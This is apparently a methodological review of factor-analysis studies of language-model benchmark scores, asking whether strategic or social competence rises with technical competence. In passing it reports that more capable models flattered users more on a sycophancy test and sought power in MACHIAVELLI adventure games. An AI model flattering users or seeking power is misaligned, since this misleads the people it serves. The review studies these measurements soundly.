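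Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, show how far apart these figures can be. They tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, from a citizenship exam to summarising news. One principal component explained 75% of the variance, while factor analysis of the same results attributed 93% to one factor and 7% to another. The two factors' shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the common variance.

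*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that component analysis ignores measurement error, so the abilities it extracts fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and predict new ones less well. Kearns also warns that the main dimension from either method can measure little besides model size.

When there is more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit equally well, and researchers choose among them by rotation. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Researchers using an oblique rotation usually look for one that gives each test a high loading on only one factor. In the example, this turns the general factor and the contrast into a technical factor and a social factor. These two factors correlate at 0.86 if tests of different kinds correlate at 0.68, and at 0.25 if they correlate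 at 0.20. One strong general factor and two closely correlated factors can therefore describe the same scores.

None of these descriptions identifies a mechanism inside the models. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical pattern in the scores, from a general ability that causes them, and cites Godfrey Thomson's 1916 argument that overlap between tests is enough to produce the pattern. If each test draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate without any single underlying ability. A general factor is evidence that scores vary together, but it doesn't establish whether a developer could remove one kind of competence and keep the other.

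### Studies of earlier models

The first large studies used models that are now several generations old. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The models included versions of GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT and ranged from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The team settled on three factors using the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against the number of factors it needs.

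The three factors were labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension tasks included summarising news and answering questions about a passage. Reasoning tasks included arithmetic word problems and pattern puzzles, and language modelling tasks involved predicting the next token in ordinary text. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance in scores. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

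Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the solution fitted poorly, scoring 0.61 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, produced much the same groups. In both analyses, BBQ, a set of questions that checks for social stereotypes, loaded on the same factor as the arithmetic problems. Burnell and colleagues suggest this is because BBQ requires a model to reason from the question rather than rely on stored associations. BBQ tests for bias rather than skill at predicting people, so its link with arithmetic is weak evidence about strategic knowledge.

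Ilić and Gignac used a far larger sample. They built 12 tests from public benchmarks and expected them to reflect four abilities known from research on people: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular fields. All the correlations between tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. The corresponding mean for people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

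The four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis pointed to one dimension, but a single-factor model also fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. Their final model had a general factor on which all 12 tests loaded and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance (the sum of its squared loadings, 7.87, divided by 12 tests). General factors in people usually account for 40% to 50%.

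Scores on a combined test of international law, business ethics and philosophy, subjects close to strategic knowledge, correlated at 0.84 with scores on a combined test of statistics, algebra and econometrics. Questions about law test knowledge of institutions, but not whether a model can predict what an official will do. Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests were all verbal and mathematical, with none of spatial ability, which may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether that factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning learned material.

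Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict how models would do on new tasks. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, including some trained mainly on code, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

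Ruan and colleagues describe their three components as capabilities, but they kept them because they were useful for prediction. The two smaller components together explained about 17% of the variance. Under the usual rule, a component is kept only if it explains more variance than an average test, which is 12.5% with eight tests, so at most one of the two could have passed. The results are therefore closer to Ilić and Gignac's than the three named capabilities suggest.

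### Studies of newer models

Epoch AI's correlations extend to models from late 2025. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which were chosen so that at least five models had taken both tests in every pair. The medians used in the example, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, come from the same data. Epoch's description is slightly inconsistent, giving the number of benchmarks as 15 in one place and swapping the two medians in another. Some of the individual correlations are also very uncertain. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

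Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of Epoch's data. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, has the largest weight at 0.30. Balrog, a set of games, and SimpleBench, one of the mixed collections that may contain social questions, both have weights of 0.27.

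A share of one half is consistent with two weakly related groups of tests, as in the example with 0.20 between kinds, but such groups would also produce a large second component. Epoch's second component was only borderline in a parallel analysis. The filled-in scores also call for caution, because they will tend to agree with the known scores if the method uses those scores to pick similar models.

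Ho and colleagues handled missing scores differently. They assumed from the start that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They modeled the expected score as σ(α(C − D)), the same S-shaped formula as in the standard model of ability. This let them place two models on the same scale even if the models had no benchmark in common, as long as other results linked them. Epoch uses this method for its Capabilities Index.

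An analysis that assumes one dimension cannot discover a second, but its prediction errors show where one is not enough. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

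The clearest recent result is in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Parallel analysis gave one factor.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
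| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-bench | Serving a simulated customer | 0.818 | 67% |
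| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The last column averages 75%, which is the factor's share of the total variance. The tests are more varied than those in the earlier studies, and the sample is large enough for the result to be fairly stable. The customer-service test is the only one in which the model deals with another agent, and its loading is the second lowest, though still high. The test depends heavily on using software tools and following company rules, so it is at best a partial test of strategic knowledge.

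Krakauer found an even stronger factor, explaining 90% of the variance, for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. He then grouped the models by release date and analysed each group on four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released between March and September 2024, and 64% for four released later. He reads the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised as developers add reasoning training.

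The evidence for that decline is very weak. Scores from four models can produce at most three components with any variance, so even random numbers would give a large first component. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Haznitrama and colleagues used a much larger sample that includes many reasoning models, and still found one factor that explains 75% of the variance. Their result doesn't reproduce the sharp fall, although the two studies used different benchmarks and methods.

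### Why the number of factors differs

Published studies have found between one and eight factors in benchmark scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight, including one it named "Social & ethical judgment".

| Study | Data | Method | Factors or components reported | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three | 82% together |
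| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | One general, one narrower | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Component analysis | Three | Nearly 80% for the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight | Threshold of 85% together |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | Component analysis | One, with a borderline second | About half for the first |
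| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Component analysis | One | 90% |

The results differ partly because the studies included different tests. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor is based on direct measures of next-token prediction, which the later studies left out. Their sample also mixed base models with models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, which weakened the correlation between those two groups of tasks. A study of chat assistants on question-and-answer benchmarks could not find the factor because it would lack both the prediction measures and the base models.

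Adding tests can change the number of factors the Kaiser criterion gives, even when the relationship between the abilities stays the same. In the four-test example with a correlation of 0.68 between kinds, the contrast between technical and social tests had an eigenvalue of 0.43. With ten tests of each kind and the same correlations, its eigenvalue rises to 1.31, while the general component still accounts for about 75% of the variance. The criterion would give one factor for the four tests and two for the twenty.

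Holm and colleagues show how much depends on the rule by running the same analysis on their own benchmark and four other sets of scores.

| Collection | Models | Tests | Factors by Kaiser criterion | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate (Danish) | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, full | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite (English) | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
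| Open LLM Leaderboard (English) | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one factor accounted for 97% and another for 3%, yet parallel analysis kept both. Chance correlations are tiny in a sample of 2,859 models, so even a factor that makes almost no difference to anyone comparing models can stand out from them as statistically real. In every collection the largest factor accounted for at least 77%, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to count small factors.

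Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser criterion with a requirement that the factors together explain at least 85% of the variance. They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, a common convention that makes factors easier to tell apart. Under that assumption, a separate factor for social and ethical judgement cannot show whether models with better social judgement also tend to be better at science. An oblique rotation or a direct comparison of the test scores could show this.

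Short tests can make abilities look more separate than they are. Random error in two tests lowers the correlation between their scores. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variance in a test's scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose strategic and technical ability correlate at 0.68, and the technical test has a reliability of 0.97 but the strategic test only 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.47, and a researcher could mistake this drop for evidence of a separate ability. Ilić and Gignac saw a possible sign of this effect in their 12 tests. The mean correlation was 0.63 among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, compared with 0.73 among all 12. Strategic tests with only a few games per model are especially prone to this error.

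The opposite error is more likely in the large collections of current scores, because they contain so few social tests. Suppose nine technical tests correlate with one another at 0.79, and one social test correlates with each of them at only 0.20. The first component then holds 74% of the variance, almost the same as the 75% Haznitrama and colleagues found. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.94, below the Kaiser criterion's cutoff of 1, so the criterion gives a single general factor. Only the social test's loading of 0.25 shows that it is weakly related to that factor. All ten loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' study are much higher, but their benchmarks don't include a dedicated test of strategic knowledge.

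Their new tests show that a strong general factor can fail to predict scores on an unusual task. They gave ten models three kinds of puzzle adapted from neuropsychology. A model's average on the puzzles correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but its score on one kind, visual pattern puzzles presented as images, correlated at only 0.09. Scores on a test of persuasion or of a model's knowledge of its own situation could correlate with standard benchmarks strongly or hardly at all.

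To test whether strategic and technical competence share a factor, researchers need at least three reliable tests of each, taken by the same models. A factor based on only one or two tests is hard to distinguish from the peculiarities of those tests. Researchers can then use an oblique rotation to estimate how closely the strategic and technical factors correlate. Publishing the loadings and that correlation alongside the number of factors would let readers see whether a "general" factor includes the strategic tests or just reflects a larger number of technical ones.

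## Separating the shared factor from model size, date and developers' choices

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can appear even if no single ability inside a model produces it. Suppose every pupil in a school, from age five to eighteen, takes a vocabulary test and a running test. The scores will correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both, and a factor analysis would produce a general factor. But sprint training would not improve anyone's vocabulary, and the correlation would nearly vanish among pupils of the same age.

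Language models differ in ways that affect almost all their scores. Some have far more parameters than others, newer models benefit from better data and methods, and a rich developer can work on many skills at once. Any of these differences could make strategic and technical scores rise together. The correlation would still be useful for forecasting as long as models keep improving in the same way, but it cannot show what would happen to strategic scores if a developer trained only technical ability.

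### Holding a third variable constant

Partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree among models that are alike in some third respect, such as size. For tests x and y and size z, the formula is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The product r_xz r_yz is the correlation the tests would have if size were their only connection. The denominator rescales the remainder to account for the variance in each test that size explains. Predicting each test score from size with a straight line and correlating the prediction errors, or residuals, gives the same answer.

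If two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.61. If each test instead correlates with size at 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.0775 / 0.2775 = 0.28, and at about 0.89 it is zero. A fairly small change in how closely the tests track size therefore determines whether most of the correlation between them remains after controlling for size.

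It therefore matters how accurately size is measured. Suppose size explains the whole correlation between the tests, but the recorded figures correlate with the true ones at only 0.80. Each test will then correlate with recorded size at 0.72 rather than 0.89, and the partial correlation will be 0.59 instead of zero. Parameter counts are an imperfect measure of size because they leave out how much text a model learned from.

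Controlling for model size can also remove too much. If larger models do better because size gives them a stronger general ability to reason, holding size constant removes much of the variation in that ability. A low partial correlation then shows that models of the same size differ little in general ability, which can be true even if such an ability exists.

### Removing model size

Kearns made this adjustment for 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under one billion to more than 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, including evaluating logical formulas, keeping track of shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. Kearns predicted each task's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count, using an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line because scores cannot rise above 100% and rarely fall far below chance. Size explained 52% of the variation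 on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic task about who is telling the truth.

Removing the effect of model size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48, and made a few correlations slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. Among models of the same size, those that did better on one task still tended to do better on the others, perhaps because they were trained on more or better text.

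A second analysis seems to show a much larger effect of model size, but it also changed how the scores were scaled. Ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then added parameter count to the model and transformed the scores, which widened differences between scores near chance and near 100%. This analysis gave three factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the single factor was an illusion created by model size. Kearns also ran the analysis with the transformed scores but without parameter count.

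| Scores transformed | Parameter count included | Largest factors, share of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Nearly all of the change comes from the transformation. Adding parameter count made almost no further difference to the shares, and size still explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three new factors. The factors were also allowed to correlate, so two large factors can describe the same scores as one dominant factor, as in the earlier example of a technical and a social factor that correlate at 0.86. There is good evidence that size inflates the correlations, but only weak evidence that it creates the general factor.

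The new factors don't divide the tasks into social and technical ones. Sarcasm, humour and causal judgement load strongly on the second factor, and logical deduction and formal fallacies load on it moderately. Recommending films groups with counting objects and working out dates. Recognising sarcasm is very different from planning around an opponent, so this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of competence are hard to tell apart in such data. The sample also contains many retrained versions of the same public models, which makes it less informative than its size suggests.

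### Removing release date

Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers use release date instead. Date probably matters a great deal. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with results spanning many years correlate more strongly, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

For the 19 models with scores on five tests, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time. Date explained 47% of the variation on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After he subtracted the trend, the first component's share of the variation across tests fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure matches a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% on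 five tests implies an average of about 0.87, so the real fall was somewhat larger than he reports.

Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened over time rests partly on the fall from 92% to 64%, but the last period includes only four models. A comparison on five tests has slightly better support. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He rules out a time trend as the cause because each period is short. But the earlier period is twice as long as the later one, and scores on the MATH benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so the trend could account for part of the difference. Each period also has only seven models, and a correlation of 0.71 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

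*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used newer models and a larger sample. It took data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, covering 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each configuration was a model at a particular reasoning setting. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so it is possible that removing the effect of date does not change the share at all.

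Other versions of the calculation gave different answers. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. For the 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two overlap because later models also tend to be larger. The shares come from a three-factor solution, although parallel analysis supported only one factor both before and after the adjustment. With a single factor, the share would be 100% by definition, leaving nothing to compare. The evidence that a dominant factor exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much of it is due to date.

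Adjusting for release date raises the same problem as adjusting for size. Newer models really are better, so subtracting the trend over time removes that improvement along with anything that merely accompanies it. Zhu points out that separating the two would require testing old and new models side by side in identical conditions, which a leaderboard cannot provide. Someone choosing between current models can avoid the problem by comparing only models released within a few months of each other.

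Zhu also tried a test that doesn't require choosing the number of factors. It hides one benchmark, predicts its scores from the other 11, and checks whether several factors predict better than a plain average. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The advantage of using several factors was clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. A single number therefore captures most of the difference between these models, but probably not all of it.

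The same procedure would suit strategic knowledge well. A researcher could hide the scores from a persuasion test and see how well technical scores predict them among models of similar age. None of the 12 benchmarks is a dedicated social test. The closest is probably τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test that had one of the lowest loadings in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues. τ²-Bench stood apart from the other three work benchmarks when Zhu grouped the tests by similarity, but a single test is weak evidence.

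### Negative correlations created by the method

Another method is to subtract the general factor from the scores and correlate what is left. Krakauer did this for the five tests and found that seven of the ten resulting correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

An average close to −0.24 would appear whatever the models were like. The five tests have almost equal weights on the first component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. For example, a model with standardised scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 has an average of 1.0, and subtracting that leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The model now appears weak on two of the tests, even though it scored well above the typical model on all five.

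The five remainders always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. If each remainder has variance v and the average covariance between pairs is c, then 5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v/4 and the average correlation is −0.25. With k equally weighted tests, the average correlation is −1/(k − 1). For a four-test set it is −0.33, so negative pairs are to be expected there too. Krakauer reports that four negative pairs in his four-test set kept their sign from one period to the next, and he takes this as a sign that the trade-offs are real. But the zero-sum constraint alone would make most pairs negative in any period.

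Only departures from −0.25 are informative, and some of Krakauer's are large. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer labels reasoning, correlate at +0.59. GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval, which Krakauer labels execution, correlate at +0.53. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. The reasoning tests are also harder than the execution tests, and this alone could produce the pattern, because the best models stop gaining on easy tests while they continue to improve on hard ones. All the remainders together make up only 10% of the variance.

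The date-adjusted scores give a more direct check for a trade-off. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.47 in those scores, so models that were good at science for their release date still tended to be good at arithmetic.

The same mistake would be easy to make with social and technical tests. In the earlier example, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.79, as do beliefs and persuasion, while a technical test and a social test correlate at 0.68. The first component contributes 0.7875 to each test's variance and to each pair's covariance. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.2125 for each test and a covariance of −0.1075 between a technical and a social test, or a correlation of −0.51. In the original scores, models that are better at mathematics tend to be more persuasive, but a researcher who saw only the −0.51 might conclude that models get worse at mathematics as they become more persuasive.

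### How developers affect the scores

Model size and release date leave much of the variation in benchmark scores unexplained. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, from its training compute, its release period and the company that made it. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all models and 45% among those from ten major developers. The company explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and 32% to 47% was specific to the individual model.

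Some developers' choices may raise scores in every subject. Cleaner data, for example, may improve a model's results in both law and chemistry, which would strengthen the general factor. Other choices favour one subject. Mertens and colleagues compared how effectively models used compute, after adjusting for company and period. On MMLU-Pro, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. On hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 186. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Because they analysed each benchmark separately, their results don't show whether the models that did unusually well in mathematics also did well elsewhere.

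Kearns warns that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, so leaderboard models are not a fair sample of those that companies train. If a company shelves a model that writes excellent code but handles conversation badly, its released models will look more balanced than the full set it trained. The correlation between technical and social scores would then partly reflect which models companies think they can sell.

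The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that language models fit on a common scale because they resemble one another, and that the direction of that scale depends on the tests. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, skills that developers were improving at the same time. Adding such tests tilts the scale towards the strengths of newer models, so part of the apparent acceleration in general capability since 2024 may come from the change in tests. The essay concedes that its evidence for this is far from conclusive. If it is right, a rising index could be good evidence of technical ability but weak evidence of strategic ability.

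### One deep ability or many separate efforts

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant, but it appears to reflect one developer's priorities. Its largest positive weights were on agent tasks, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). It had negative weights on video questions (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component separates models by developer rather than by overall ability.

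Anthropic, which makes Claude, had focused on agents that write code. Epoch interprets the component as a sign that this work did not fully carry over to advanced mathematics. The finding concerns models from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

Epoch AI compares two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

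Both explanations predict a strong general factor, so counting factors cannot distinguish between them. Partial correlations help only a little. If scores still correlate among models of the same size and date, the cause might be a common ability, or well-funded companies paying for progress in every field. Epoch considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, spending that would be less necessary if progress in one area spread easily to the rest. But it adds that developers might buy such data even if training on it generalises well.

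Analyses with more than one dimension do find finer structure. A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model scores on four abilities instead of one. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the modellers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts on every ability and that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. The four abilities cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. They predicted left-out scores considerably better than a single index did. None of them represents persuasion or understanding of other people, so the extension shows that technical competence has parts but not whether strategic competence varies with them.

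### What technical training alone should do

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they imply for a developer who trains a model only on technical work. The table shows these implications, taking each explanation literally.

| Situation | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives a general model extra training in mathematics and code only | Social scores rise along with the technical ones | Social scores stay the same, or fall if the training displaces earlier learning |
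| A developer trains a new model from scratch on technical text only | The model reasons well about people once it has the relevant facts | The model is poor at social tasks until someone trains it on them |
| Someone tests existing models on an unusual task that nobody has trained for | The models with the highest general scores do best | General scores predict little |
| Customers lose interest in social skills | Social scores keep rising | Social scores stop rising |

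The predictions for the first situation can be given rough numbers. If technical and social scores correlate at 0.68 between models, a model that is one standard deviation better on technical tests will on average be 0.68 standard deviations better on social ones. Technical training that raises a model's technical score by one standard deviation should then raise its social score by about 0.68 standard deviations if the deep explanation is right, and leave it unchanged if the contingent explanation is right. A result in between would suggest that technical and social tasks share some skills, such as keeping track of a long chain of steps, but otherwise need separate training.

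The second situation needs more care, because even a very strong general ability cannot supply facts a model has never seen. A model trained only on physics and software would not know which office in a ministry handles permits, so low scores on questions about institutions would not be evidence against the deep explanation. A fair test would give the model the facts it needs and then ask what each person is likely to do.

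Epoch AI proposes a version of the third situation, in which researchers build an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. It sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily judge which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

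The first situation is the easiest to study because researchers can test the same model before and after technical training, so its size and developer don't change. They still have to check that the extra training contains no social material and that the model hasn't just become better at following the format of the tests.

If technical training left social scores unchanged, that would count against the deep explanation, but the model would still lack the safety that a developer might hope for from a purely technical system. It would keep what it learned about people and institutions from its pretraining text, so it would have both kinds of competence even though each needed its own training. Under the contingent explanation, a developer who wants a model without strategic knowledge has to keep that knowledge out from the start or find a way to remove it.

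## Checking whether social scores rise with technical scores

A more direct approach than counting factors is to compute a capability score for each model from technical and general benchmarks, excluding every social test, and then check whether models with higher scores also do better on a social or strategic test. The result is evidence only about whether the abilities vary together across models, not about whether they coexist in a model or can be separated.

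### From a capability score to a correlation

This check follows the method that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety mostly measure how capable a model is. To test this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, standardised each benchmark and ran a principal component analysis. A model's capability score is its value on the first component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time, scored 4.85.

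The next step is to rank the models by capability, rank them again by the test in question, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. When no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a social test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

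Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages and give two reference points for judging them. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the paper's own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

### The 2024 results and their signs

The table gives the most relevant results. Ren and colleagues defined every measure so that a higher score means a safer model, and the second column shows what a high score means on each one.

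| Test | A high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
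| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Its biology score correlates with capability at −87.5% because Ren and colleagues reversed the scale, so that more correct answers give a lower score. Reversing a ranking changes only the sign of a rank correlation. In the five-model example, the reversed ranks are 4, 5, 3, 1, 2, the squared differences add up to 36, and ρ is −0.80. Accuracy on the biology questions therefore correlates with capability at +87.5%, which means that more capable models tend to know more about dangerous biology. In these models, harmful technical knowledge rose with general ability even more closely than graduate science did.

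ETHICS is the closest test in this set to a test of strategic knowledge, since anyone planning around other people needs to know what they will condemn. Its scores correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on GPQA, a purely technical test. With 26 models, the true correlation for ETHICS could be anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful.

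The published correlations are all with the capability score, but they set a minimum for the correlation between a social test and a technical one. If two tests correlate with a third measure at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other is at least r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). If the same models took every test, ETHICS must correlate at 0.28 or more with GPQA and at 0.44 or more with the hazardous biology questions, and the actual correlations are probably higher.

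Model size may explain much of the correlation between ETHICS and capability scores. ETHICS correlated with training compute at 81.6%, and among base models the capability score correlated with compute at 96.5%. If the 96.5% figure also holds for chat models, the partial correlation between ETHICS and capability, with compute held constant, is only about 0.23.

The negative results for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy concern propensity, or how models tend to behave. More capable models flattered users more, which doesn't show that they were better at working out what users wanted. In MACHIAVELLI's adventure games, a model that plays well can also gain more power, so a poor safety score may reflect skill as well as inclination. The scores also differed little between models. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of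 moral behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case. Both MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test belong outside the strategic set when checking whether strategic and technical scores rise together.

The capability score is also an imperfect measure of technical skill, because several of its 12 benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and COPA, test whether a model can predict what would naturally happen next in an everyday situation. Part of a social test's correlation with the score may therefore come from common sense about people rather than from mathematics or science. Later studies also report correlations with single benchmarks, which makes it possible to check this.

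### Predicting what people will say and do

A model that plans around people has to predict them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They asked 45 models to predict how a group of people had divided between the options. The score compares the model's error with the error of assuming an even split:

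S = 100 × (1 − error of the prediction / error of an even split)

If 70% of people chose the first of two options, predicting an even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% is wrong by 10 points, half as much, so it scores 50. The published scores use the average even-split error for the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Within each family of models, scores generally rose with the logarithm of the parameter count.

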